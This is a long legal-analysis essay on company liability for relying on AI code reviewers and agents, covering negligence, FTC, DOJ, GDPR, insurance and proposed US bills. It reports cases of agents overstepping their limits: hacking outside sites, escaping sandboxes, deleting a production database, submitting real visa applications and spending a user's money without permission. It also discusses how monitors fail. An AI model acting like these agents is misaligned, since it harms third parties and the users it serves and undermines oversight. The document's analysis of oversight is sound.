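In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client of the company Delve, published an account based on leaked audit reports. *Delve* alleged that the company hosted public pages listing security measures that its clients had never put in place. The American Bazaar quotes further allegations, including invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and a product with "little real automation or AI". The leak reportedly contained 494 reports, 493 of them nearly identical, down to the same typing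 error. The most serious allegation, described in IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), is that audit conclusions existed before the end of the period the auditors were supposed to observe.

Delve denied all this. It said that it doesn't issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their conclusions, and that what looked like ready-made evidence was standard templates. Its founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). But Delve also offered its customers free repeat audits and said it was dropping audit firms that did not meet its standards. The chief executive admitted that "we grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", as quoted in TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance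 Startup Delve*.

Inc. reported that Delve has lost its place in the startup accelerator Y Combinator's directory and that several clients have said they are moving to competitors. Neither fact proves fraud, and none of this coverage reports a finding by a court or regulator. Templates could explain much of the identical wording, awkward as it is for Delve, but they could not explain a conclusion written before the evidence existed.

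If the allegations are true, Delve's clients were not all equally innocent. A client could easily have believed that a real auditor had checked its settings, but it could hardly have thought that minutes were genuine if its own directors had never held the board meeting they described.

### What theater changes in law

Gross negligence is more serious than ordinary negligence, and its definition varies among American states. California courts describe it as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonably careful person would do. Texas also requires that the defendant actually knew of an extreme risk and went ahead anyway. A retailer that bought an AI reviewer and never looked at it again might conceivably meet the California definition, but in Texas the customer would also need evidence of what the retailer knew.

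The difference between ordinary and gross negligence often decides how much one company can recover from another. Under its 2007 contract with Heartland, Trustwave was liable only for gross negligence, and Delta is trying to prove gross negligence against CrowdStrike because their contract limits liability. In Tennessee, the difference can also decide whether customers can sue together, since the state's protection against class actions does not cover grossly negligent companies. English courts generally don't treat gross negligence as a separate wrong, so the difference matters there mainly when a contract uses the phrase.

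Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Some US states allow them for gross negligence, while others require more. California requires clear and convincing evidence of fraud, oppression or malice, and malice can include a conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager must have been involved. An engineer's message to a colleague that the AI reviewer "passes everything" would therefore hurt the company's case less than the same words in a memo to the head of security, particularly if the memo got no reply. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. English courts rarely award such damages, but one recognized ground is that the defendant calculated that it would profit from the wrong even after paying compensation.

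A security check isn't only for show just because the company knows its AI reviewer is imperfect. A retailer that knows its reviewer misses one dangerous change in five, and therefore has people read the riskiest changes, has paid attention to the danger. A retailer that had the same figure in its files and did nothing about it would look much worse.

A security check that is only for show can also make a company's promise deceptive. Suppose the retailer's website states that "every change undergoes an independent security review". That may be literally true, since an outside vendor's model reads every change, but a customer would take it to mean that the review can find problems. If the retailer knows it can't, the statement is misleading whether or not any data ever leaks, and the customer may have a claim under a state consumer protection law even where she has none under negligence law.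 Her claim would be weaker if the retailer had said only that it "takes security seriously", because courts often dismiss such vague phrases as sales talk.

### Signs of an empty AI reviewer

People rarely write down that their security check is only for show, so a court would usually have to infer what the company knew from how it ran the reviewer. But nearly every suspicious sign has a possible innocent explanation.

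One obvious sign is a reviewer that almost never blocks anything. But where little is dangerous, there is little to block. If a reviewer examines *n* changes, a share *d* of them is dangerous, and it catches a share *c* of those, then the chance that it correctly blocks nothing at all is roughly

$$P(\text{no blocks}) \approx e^{-n\,d\,c}$$

In the invented retailer example, one change in 1,000 is dangerous. A good reviewer that catches 80 percent of dangerous changes has about a 45 percent chance of blocking nothing in its first 1,000 changes, so blocking nothing over that short a period is no evidence against it. Over 10,000 changes, the chance falls to about one in 3,000. Of those 10,000, the 500 changes that touch customer data include nine of the ten dangerous ones, and a good reviewer would have about a one in 1,300 chance of blocking none of the 500. The customer's lawyer should ask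 for the block rate on that group.

All of this depends on the share that is dangerous, which nobody knows exactly. Topflight Apps repeats an allegation that 259 of the leaked Delve reports, each on a different company, recorded no security incidents. If one company in 20 had an incident worth reporting during the period covered, that result would be almost impossible by chance. If only one in 100 did, it would happen about 7 percent of the time. A reviewer may also have nothing to block because the agent has clear instructions, as happened once Yang and colleagues had stated the limits of each task.

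Planted faults avoid this problem because the tester knows how many there are. Without undercover tests, the TSA could have counted the weapons it found but not the ones it missed. An engineer at the retailer could remove the ownership check from 20 copies of real changes and run the reviewer on them, probably in a day or two. If it caught none, the retailer could be fairly confident that it catches fewer than 15 percent of such mistakes. A company may have a good reason for not running a test like this. It may have replayed its own past flaws, as Airbnb did, or relied on a recent independent test of the same model with the same settings, as a small shop might reasonably do. A vendor's assurance that the reviewer is excellent is a poorer reason. If a company decided against testing because it feared the result, that decision is evidence that it suspected the reviewer would miss these mistakes.

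Ignored warnings are harder to interpret. Some AI reviewers comment on sound code nearly as often as on faulty code, so an engineer who dismisses most of the comments may be using good judgment. The records should show whether anyone read the serious ones. OpenAI's responders made a bad decision about the June alert, but they looked into it, unlike a team that overrides every block within seconds. Approval fatigue might explain why one engineer overrode blocks that quickly, but it would not excuse a manager who had months of override logs and did nothing.

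A company may still be liable when an employee ignores a warning because of an honest mistake. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at a fire alarm company ignored a signal from a Manhattan skyscraper, wrongly believing that the alarm was out of service. New York's highest court held that a trial should decide whether this was gross negligence, and that if it was, the company's contract would not protect it.

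An AI reviewer is for show if the company tells customers or auditors that it approves changes before release, but its "block" verdict only adds a comment and the change goes live anyway. A reviewer that reads logs doesn't need the power to block changes, because its job is to find trouble afterwards, and Schneier counts investigation and emergency response among the best defenses. The claimant's expert should check what happens when the reviewer crashes or takes too long. Some companies might let the change through to avoid delaying work, which is defensible for a typo fix but much less so for a change to a page of customer addresses.

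The Delve allegations are a reason to compare a reviewer's verdicts across different changes. A reviewer that gives the same reasons for approving a new button and a new login system may not have examined either. Here too, the innocent explanation is that the reviewer uses a template. Running it again on a version of the change with an obvious flaw is an easy way to test this. If it approves that version in the same words, a template can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewer also missed the flaw.

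On the facts so far, the reviewer could block a change, and nobody at the retailer had reason to think it was useless. The retailer relied on a check that may have been weak without finding out whether it was, which is ordinary carelessness at most. Suppose instead that an engineer had tested the reviewer in the spring with 20 missing ownership checks, and it had approved 18 of them. She reported this to the head of engineering, who kept the reviewer as the only check because the website already advertised it. The leak, the product and the customer's loss would be the same, but the customer's lawyer could ask a jury for punitive damages.

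## What do regulators, boards and insurers ask after a security failure?

Before the customer sues, a regulator could open an investigation into why the retailer trusted its AI reviewer. The company's directors will want to know who approved the arrangement, and its insurer will check whether the policy covers the leak. The tests differ depending on who is asking. Shareholders who sue the directors, for example, have to prove something much worse than carelessness.

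### How the FTC judges security

The United States has no general federal law on how companies must protect personal data. The FTC relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the statutory test, quoted in Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

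The leading case concerned the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC alleged that they took card details from more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it which precautions the law required. In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could break the law, not to know "with ascertainable certainty" what security the FTC expected (quoted in *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority*).

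The court described the test in terms close to the Hand formula. According to the National Law Review, it weighed "the probability and expected size of reasonably unavoidable harms to consumers" against the cost of stronger security. The court also thought a company could learn what was expected from the FTC's published guide and its complaints against other companies. After the second hack, JD Supra reports, the judges thought it "should have been painfully clear" to Wyndham that its practices might fail the test. The ruling only let the FTC's case continue, and Wyndham settled later that year.

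The retailer's shoppers could not have avoided the leak, because they could not see how the company reviewed its code. Much of the argument would therefore be about costs and benefits. On the invented figures used earlier, having people read the 500 changes that touch customer data costs $50,000 a year and prevents $450,000 of harm. The FTC would not need to prove that the retailer owed a particular shopper a duty. It could also act before anything leaked, because the statute covers practices that are likely to cause injury. The retailer's best reply might be that exposing names, addresses and purchases is not a substantial injury.

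### What FTC orders require

The FTC's power to order improvements has limits. LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients through a file-sharing program on an employee's computer. The FTC ordered it to set up a reasonable security program, but in 2018 another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw the order out. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the judges assumed without deciding that negligent security could be an unfair practice. They rejected the order because it did not tell LabMD to stop any specific practice and required it "to meet an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

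To enforce such an order, the FTC has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company broke it. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a business-friendly legal group, the court thought the FTC could never prove this when the order relied on a word as vague as "reasonable". Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data security orders had the same weakness. Reasonableness can therefore be too vague for an order about what a company must do next, even when it is clear enough to judge what the company has already done.

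The FTC responded by writing more specific orders, such as its 2025 order against the web-hosting company GoDaddy. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy had failed to keep track of its equipment, install updates, or properly log and monitor security events, and that intruders had repeatedly got into its customers' websites between 2019 and 2022. GoDaddy settled. The order bans it from misrepresenting its security, requires a comprehensive security program with listed safeguards, and makes it hire an independent assessor to examine that program at the start and every two years after.

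A similar order against the retailer could address the AI reviewer directly by requiring yearly tests with planted flaws, or human review of changes to customer data. Either requirement would be specific enough to enforce. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but a company that breaks an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. A second leak could therefore cost the retailer far more than the first.

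### Ferguson's view of AI agents

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he won't accept an agent's autonomy as an excuse. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, an interviewer asked him about OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website. According to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), he replied that he would keep resisting the idea that agents "break loose" or "have wills and desires of their own". In many of these cases, he said, the audit trails would show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

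Ferguson is right about responsibility but too confident about the facts. OpenAI told its agents to hack test targets but never told them to attack Hugging Face. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently broke its written rules. Brinsa (2026) offers a better explanation in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, arguing that the PocketOS agent disobeyed its instructions but never exceeded its access. A person had decided to give it that access, and that decision is still the underlying cause of the damage.

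Ferguson would presumably say the same of AI reviewers, so blaming the reviewer would fail with him, as it would under California's AB 316. He might be more lenient with the reviewer's vendor. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson argued that the seller of a tool with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will break the law with it. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. But Ferguson supported a case the FTC brought on the same day as Rytr's against a company that had exaggerated what its AI could do, so a vendor that exaggerated its reviewer's accuracy could expect less leniency.

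None of this has the force of law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates "a de facto federal standard" for logging. That seems premature because, as Brinsa notes, no rule or court decision supports it yet. But given Ferguson's emphasis, the FTC is likely to ask companies for audit trails.

By early October the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan says the investigation reportedly covers controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data, and cases in which agents escaped their sandboxes. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported that the FTC also planned to seek testimony from executives. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues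 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

### Late reporting

On October 9 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, warned developers about reporting incidents late. Anthropic had just told it about several incidents that the company had discovered in late September. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

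Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the task force's full statement. The task force called reporting "not optional" and said companies must report incidents involving their models "immediately" and repair the harm. It said it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But the statement cites no statute, sets no deadline in hours or days, and names no penalty, so it is hard to see how the government would enforce it. It is also addressed to AI companies, which may not include a retailer that only uses an agent.

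The government has since also encouraged companies to report incidents. Hoefer reports that the task force put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process, and that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. In mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force advised agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents. Companies that look harder for problems find more of them, so penalizing every report would give them less reason to look.

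Concealing a security failure usually puts the people involved at greater legal risk than carelessness does. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation after he hid a 2016 breach from the agency. The charges concerned the concealment, so the jury did not have to decide whether Uber's security had been reasonable.

The retailer might not have to notify anyone under American breach notification laws. Every state has such a law, but most cover only certain kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers and bank details, and the orders page showed names, addresses and purchases.

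### What federal prosecutors ask

On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors how to judge AI controls at companies under criminal investigation. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains that the guidance creates no new legal duties and requires no particular test or method of record-keeping. The Justice Department now calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term it also uses for ordinary AI tools, so an AI code reviewer would count.

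A careless leak is not normally a crime, and under Blanche's memo, unexpected behavior by an AI system does not create criminal liability by itself. The guidance still shows what the government considers good oversight. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do, what tools they use to track the risks, and how managers learn about incidents and respond to them. Technical permissions or an instruction to follow the law don't prove on their own that a company's controls work. In the Department of Justice's announcement (2026), official Stephen Weiss urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing".

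Prosecutors may also give credit to a sensible program that failed. According to the memo, as quoted by Smalley, detecting a problem in time to fix and report it can "strongly support" a finding that the program worked. A retailer that discovered the faulty orders page on its own within a day would be in a much better position than one that learned of it from a journalist.

### The collapse of the SEC's SolarWinds case

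The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, tried to go further and largely failed. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to software made by SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of misleading investors and argued that the company's weak security also violated a law requiring public companies to keep adequate "internal accounting controls".

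Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. He held that the term "accounting controls" refers to controls over a company's financial records, and that Congress had not used it to give the SEC authority over passwords and network security. He also rejected the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack, saying they relied on hindsight. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was false, but the SEC dropped that claim in November 2025 without a trial.

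The SEC is therefore unlikely to decide whether an AI reviewer was good enough. But the claim that survived longest was that a company had overstated its security. A listed retailer would risk the same claim if it praised its AI reviewer to investors while its own tests showed that the reviewer missed most planted flaws.

### Europe puts the burden on the company

European law imposes a general security duty that the United States lacks. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires measures that ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk. A company may weigh the state of the art and the cost of the measures against the likelihood and severity of harm, which resembles the comparison made in negligence cases. Article 32 also calls for a process, where appropriate, for regularly testing whether the security works. A retailer that had never tested its AI reviewer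 would have trouble explaining why.

The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply Article 32 of the GDPR in case C-340/21, decided in December 2023. Hackers had published data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and one of them sued because she feared someone would misuse her data. The court held that a breach does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, so national courts must examine the actual measures and risks. But the organization that held the data must prove that its measures were appropriate, and it can't escape liability merely because criminals did the damage.

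The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how good the AI reviewer was. Suppose the retailer never measured the reviewer's miss rate and the vendor has since retired the model. In an American negligence case, the shopper has to supply the missing evidence, perhaps by hiring an expensive expert, whereas under the GDPR the retailer has to supply it.

The court also held that fear of misuse can count as damage if the claimant proves it. That would help shoppers who have lost no money but whose home addresses have been seen by strangers. The ruling does not bind British courts, since Britain had already left the EU, but Britain kept Article 32 in its own law. In 2025 England's Court of Appeal accepted in *Farley v Paymaster* that people can be compensated for objectively well-founded fear, though not for purely speculative fear.

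Regulators enforce Article 32 as well. In October 2025 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over an attack in which hackers stole data about 6.6 million people. Capita's software raised an alert within ten minutes of the malicious file arriving. Capita aimed to respond to such alerts within an hour but took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. It had also tested some systems holding millions of records only once, when it put them into service.

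Capita's detector worked, and the company was fined largely for what people failed to do before and after the alert. A company that uses an AI reviewer to sort alerts should expect the regulator to ask who reads the serious ones and how quickly. The problem with one-off tests applies to code review too. A test from the day the retailer installed its reviewer would be poor evidence a year later, especially if the vendor had changed the model.

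A company in the EU or Britain must normally report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The rule covers a customer's order history, which most American state breach-notification laws do not.

### When directors are liable

Shareholders can sue a company's directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Any money goes to the company, so the retailer's shopper would gain nothing. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the standard for failed oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996). Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they consciously ignored the risks it reported. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

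SolarWinds shareholders sued the company's directors, alleging that the board had neglected cybersecurity and citing a warning about the password "solarwinds123". The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, but the full board allegedly heard nothing from either about it for more than two years. In 2022, Judge Sam Glasscock called this less than ideal oversight but dismissed the case, because the directors had set up some system for overseeing cybersecurity and the complaint did not show that they knew about the warnings and ignored them. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

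This standard is lenient, and it awkwardly leaves a director who never hears bad news safer than one who hears it and hesitates. But a board can't simply arrange not to hear, because having no reporting system at all is the other way to lose a *Caremark* case. Glasscock also noted that successful claims had usually involved companies that broke the law, and he was reluctant to treat poor security against criminals the same way. An FTC order would change that, because directors who knew the retailer was ignoring an order to have people review changes to customer data would be letting it break the law.

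Delaware's courts decided in 2023 that senior officers, like directors, have oversight duties. In the scenario where an engineer reports that the AI reviewer approved 18 of 20 planted flaws, the head of engineering knows about the report and may be an officer, while the directors know only if somebody tells them. The head of engineering is therefore more exposed than the board, although shareholders would still have to prove bad faith.

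English directors owe the company a seemingly stricter duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence, but shareholders rarely bring derivative claims and need a judge's permission to continue them.

### How contracts move the loss

A contract often determines who pays, though it doesn't change how careful the retailer was. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous year. If the retailer pays its review vendor $50,000 a year and a leak costs $500,000, this cap leaves the retailer with at least $450,000 of the loss, even when the vendor is entirely at fault. Vendors often exclude liability for lost profits as well.

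A retailer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a separate, higher cap for data breaches, or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover claims by outsiders such as the shopper. An indemnity from a small startup may be worth little after a large leak, because the same faulty reviewer may have approved changes for a hundred other customers, all claiming at once.

The retailer should also check the contract and the product's documentation for instructions it is expected to follow. If the vendor advises customers to have people review sensitive changes and the retailer doesn't, the vendor will blame the retailer for the leak. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court strike down an unreasonable limit on liability for negligence, though judges are reluctant to do so for a business that negotiated its own terms.

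None of this binds the shopper, who isn't a party to the vendor's contract. Her own agreement with the retailer may matter more. American retailers' terms of sale often require arbitration and rule out class actions, and courts usually enforce these terms. If her claim is too small to pursue alone, such terms could end it before anyone asks about the AI reviewer.

### What the new insurance exclusions remove

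In January 2026, new exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the industry, wrote them for general liability policies, which cover a business against claims by outsiders. The exclusions are optional, so a business has to check whether its insurer has added one.

| Exclusion | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
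|---|---|
| Broadest form | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes some privacy violations |
| Narrower form | Only personal and advertising injury |
| Products form | Bodily injury and property damage caused by the business's products or finished work |

Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. The retailer's coding agent clearly fits this definition. A reviewer that writes comments probably does too, while a classifier that answers only "allow" or "block" is more debatable. Even if the reviewer fell outside the definition, that would not help the retailer much, because the agent wrote the faulty page and the leak would still arise from generative AI.

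The exclusions probably matter less for data leaks than they seem to, because many general liability policies have excluded leaks of personal information for about a decade, and companies buy separate cyber insurance for those. The new wording is a bigger change for a business whose AI agent could injure somebody or damage equipment. Insurers are also writing exclusions for other policies. W. R. Berkley, for example, has drafted a very broad one for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Directors should check whether their company's insurance would pay for a suit about AI oversight.

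Even without an exclusion, a company can lose its cover if it answers the insurer's questions incorrectly. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to require a second login step to access its systems but had used it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy before the court ruled.

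The retailer could make a similar mistake innocently. Suppose its renewal application states that a second engineer reviews every code change. That was true two years ago, but an AI reviewer has since taken over, and the finance department copied last year's answer. The insurer could then argue that it priced the policy for a precaution that no longer existed.

### What OpenAI changed

After its July breach, OpenAI tightened both its network limits and its monitoring, so it evidently thought it needed both. This is one company's judgment of what review requires.

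That is sensible, since a monitor might detect an escape that a limit failed to prevent. But a new monitor won't help much if staff respond to its alerts as they did in June. The important change for another company to copy would be a rule about who must stop a run, on what evidence, and how fast. A court would not treat OpenAI's choices as a standard for an online retailer, which runs no hacking tests, but a claimant could cite them to show that such precautions are practical.

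### The records they all ask for

Regulators, directors, insurers and courts apply different tests but need much the same evidence. According to Robinson, Blanche wants prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions and warnings around its use of AI, and of what the AI did. Justine Phillips, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told Bloomberg Law that lawsuits will push companies to document how they used AI to write code, so they can show their security was reasonable. Four kinds of record matter most for an AI reviewer.

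| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Test results | The flaws the company planted or replayed, how many the reviewer missed, and the model, instructions and settings it tested |
| Block rates | How often the reviewer blocked a change, with a separate figure for changes that touch customer data |
| Overrides | Who overrode a block, when, for what reason, and whether anyone checked afterwards |
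| Acceptance of remaining risk | Who decided that the reviewer was good enough, what they knew, and when they would reconsider |

These records are worth keeping even though some will be embarrassing, because a bad test result is most damaging when nobody made a decision in response to it.

The company also needs access to the evidence. Some AI providers offer "zero data retention", meaning they don't store prompts and outputs. Robinson reports that prosecutors should ask whether choosing this was reasonable given the risks, whether the company kept other evidence, and whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several companies' systems. The retailer can address most of these questions by keeping its own record of each verdict, the version of the code the reviewer read, and the name of the model.

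Companies have good reasons not to keep everything, because prompts can contain passwords or customers' details that a thief could steal from a large archive. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A company could reasonably remove personal details from its logs and delete routine approvals after a set period, as long as it applies the policy consistently and stops deleting once it expects a lawsuit or investigation. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company if it destroyed them to keep them from the other side.

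A company can't always keep its investigation of a leak secret by having lawyers commission it. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway.

The fourth record is probably the most likely to be missing, because an AI reviewer can become the only check without anyone deciding that it should. Engineers find its comments useful, then stop reading low-risk changes, then stop reading the rest. The retailer could have prevented this by having its head of engineering sign a one-page record of the reviewer's miss rate, the changes that people must still read, and the date of the next test. She would have had to find out the miss rate before signing.

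## What would the proposed liability laws change?

A signed record of the AI reviewer's miss rate would help the retailer in a negligence case because it is evidence of care. The same record would hardly help a defendant under some proposed liability laws, because care would no longer be a defense. Under other proposals, liability would still depend on care, and some would protect a company that had met conditions set in advance. Congress has passed none of the federal bills. Most of them target the companies that build AI, so they would affect OpenAI or the review vendor more than the retailer.

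### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would treat AI systems as products and let people sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
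- The system did not live up to a specific promise the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous at the time of sale or distribution.

Harm under the bill includes financial loss and emotional distress as well as physical injury and property damage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* also defines AI systems broadly, to include software that uses machine learning, "statistical or symbolic models", or other computational methods to affect decisions. An AI reviewer clearly qualifies, and the fixed-rule program that passed CrowdStrike's faulty update might too.

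A review vendor accused of careless design could use its test results in its defense. The claimant would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. She might point to a stricter setting, like the first stage of Anthropic's classifier, which missed far fewer dangerous commands than the full system. The vendor would reply that this stage is not a reasonable alternative because it blocks one harmless command in twelve. The claimant would not need to prove there was a reasonable alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but the bill does not define that phrase, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* also notes.

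The bill also lets a court infer a defect without proof of what was wrong. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not be solely the result of other causes. An agent deleting a live database during a routine task fits this description well, but a reviewer missing one faulty change does not, since even the best reviewers tested so far miss about one flaw in five. The inference would therefore help people harmed by agents more than people harmed by a reviewer's mistake.

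If the claim is instead that a system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". But the claimant must still show a defect, and the bill does not explain how a court should recognize one in this kind of claim. A judge might well consider the miss rate and the cost of a better reviewer. The vendor's tests could then still help its defense, as evidence about the product rather than the vendor's care.

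The bill fits the Hugging Face breach poorly. The strict liability claim concerns a product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the damage. The bill also gives the right to sue to individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers, which seems to leave out companies like Hugging Face, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

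### What the AI LEAD Act would mean for the retailer

A deployer counts as a developer under the bill only if it substantially modifies the AI system or intentionally misuses it. A retailer that used its AI reviewer as the vendor intended would have done neither. If the vendor was in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the retailer from the federal claim. The shopper could still sue the retailer for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

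If the vendor had gone bankrupt or was beyond the reach of American courts, the retailer could be liable in the vendor's place, and to the same extent, however carefully it had tested the reviewer. It could try to recover the money from the vendor, but a bankrupt startup is unlikely to be able to pay. A retailer choosing between two reviewers would therefore have to compare the vendors' finances as well as the reviewers' miss rates.

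Contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability would also become unenforceable under the bill. Courts might then reject the common cap of one year's fees, particularly if a leak caused $500,000 in losses and the subscription cost $50,000. The bill would apply to any suit filed after it becomes law, even over earlier harm, so it could cover leaks happening now.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

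Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Reports differ on whether the bill had been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) mentions only plans to introduce it.

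The proposed law would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether the current statute covers a company whose agent acted without human instruction. By contrast, Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did what these agents did would be committing a crime.

According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the fullest account of the bill's terms, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators and developers could face civil suits and criminal charges, and both the federal government and state attorneys general could prosecute.

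A good AI reviewer could be most of a developer's defense under this bill if it was running, since checking each action before it happens is an obvious safeguard against hacking. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack because it was testing that ability, but Auto-review was off. OpenAI would have to argue that its network limits were reasonable without Auto-review, even after the June alert and the July takeover of its package service.

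"Should have known" is a test for carelessness, which is an unusual basis for a serious crime. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) had described Hawley's plan as making companies liable for "reckless design". Recklessness is harder to prove because it requires awareness of the risk. A developer that sincerely trusted a weak reviewer without testing it would probably be careless but not reckless, so the choice of test could decide whether it had committed a crime.

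The retailer's leak falls outside the bill, since the retailer's agent wrote a faulty page and did not hack anyone.

### Other bills built on care

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft she released in March 2026, would reach the retailer more directly. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would require deployers as well as developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg says it would also allow strict liability claims, so using a good reviewer would be a defense to some claims under the bill but not others.

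The AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026 as S. 5051, covers agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers. In one case cited in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission. Under a June draft from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), such agents would have to act with the care, skill and diligence of "an ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position. They would also have to keep real-time records for the user.

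This standard could be much stricter than negligence, although it sounds similar. If a court judged the agent's own conduct, a company with an excellent reviewer would still be in breach whenever its agent did something a prudent person would not. The bill also leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). None of this would apply to the retailer's coding agent, because it is not a consumer's agent.

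### Proposals that would make care irrelevant

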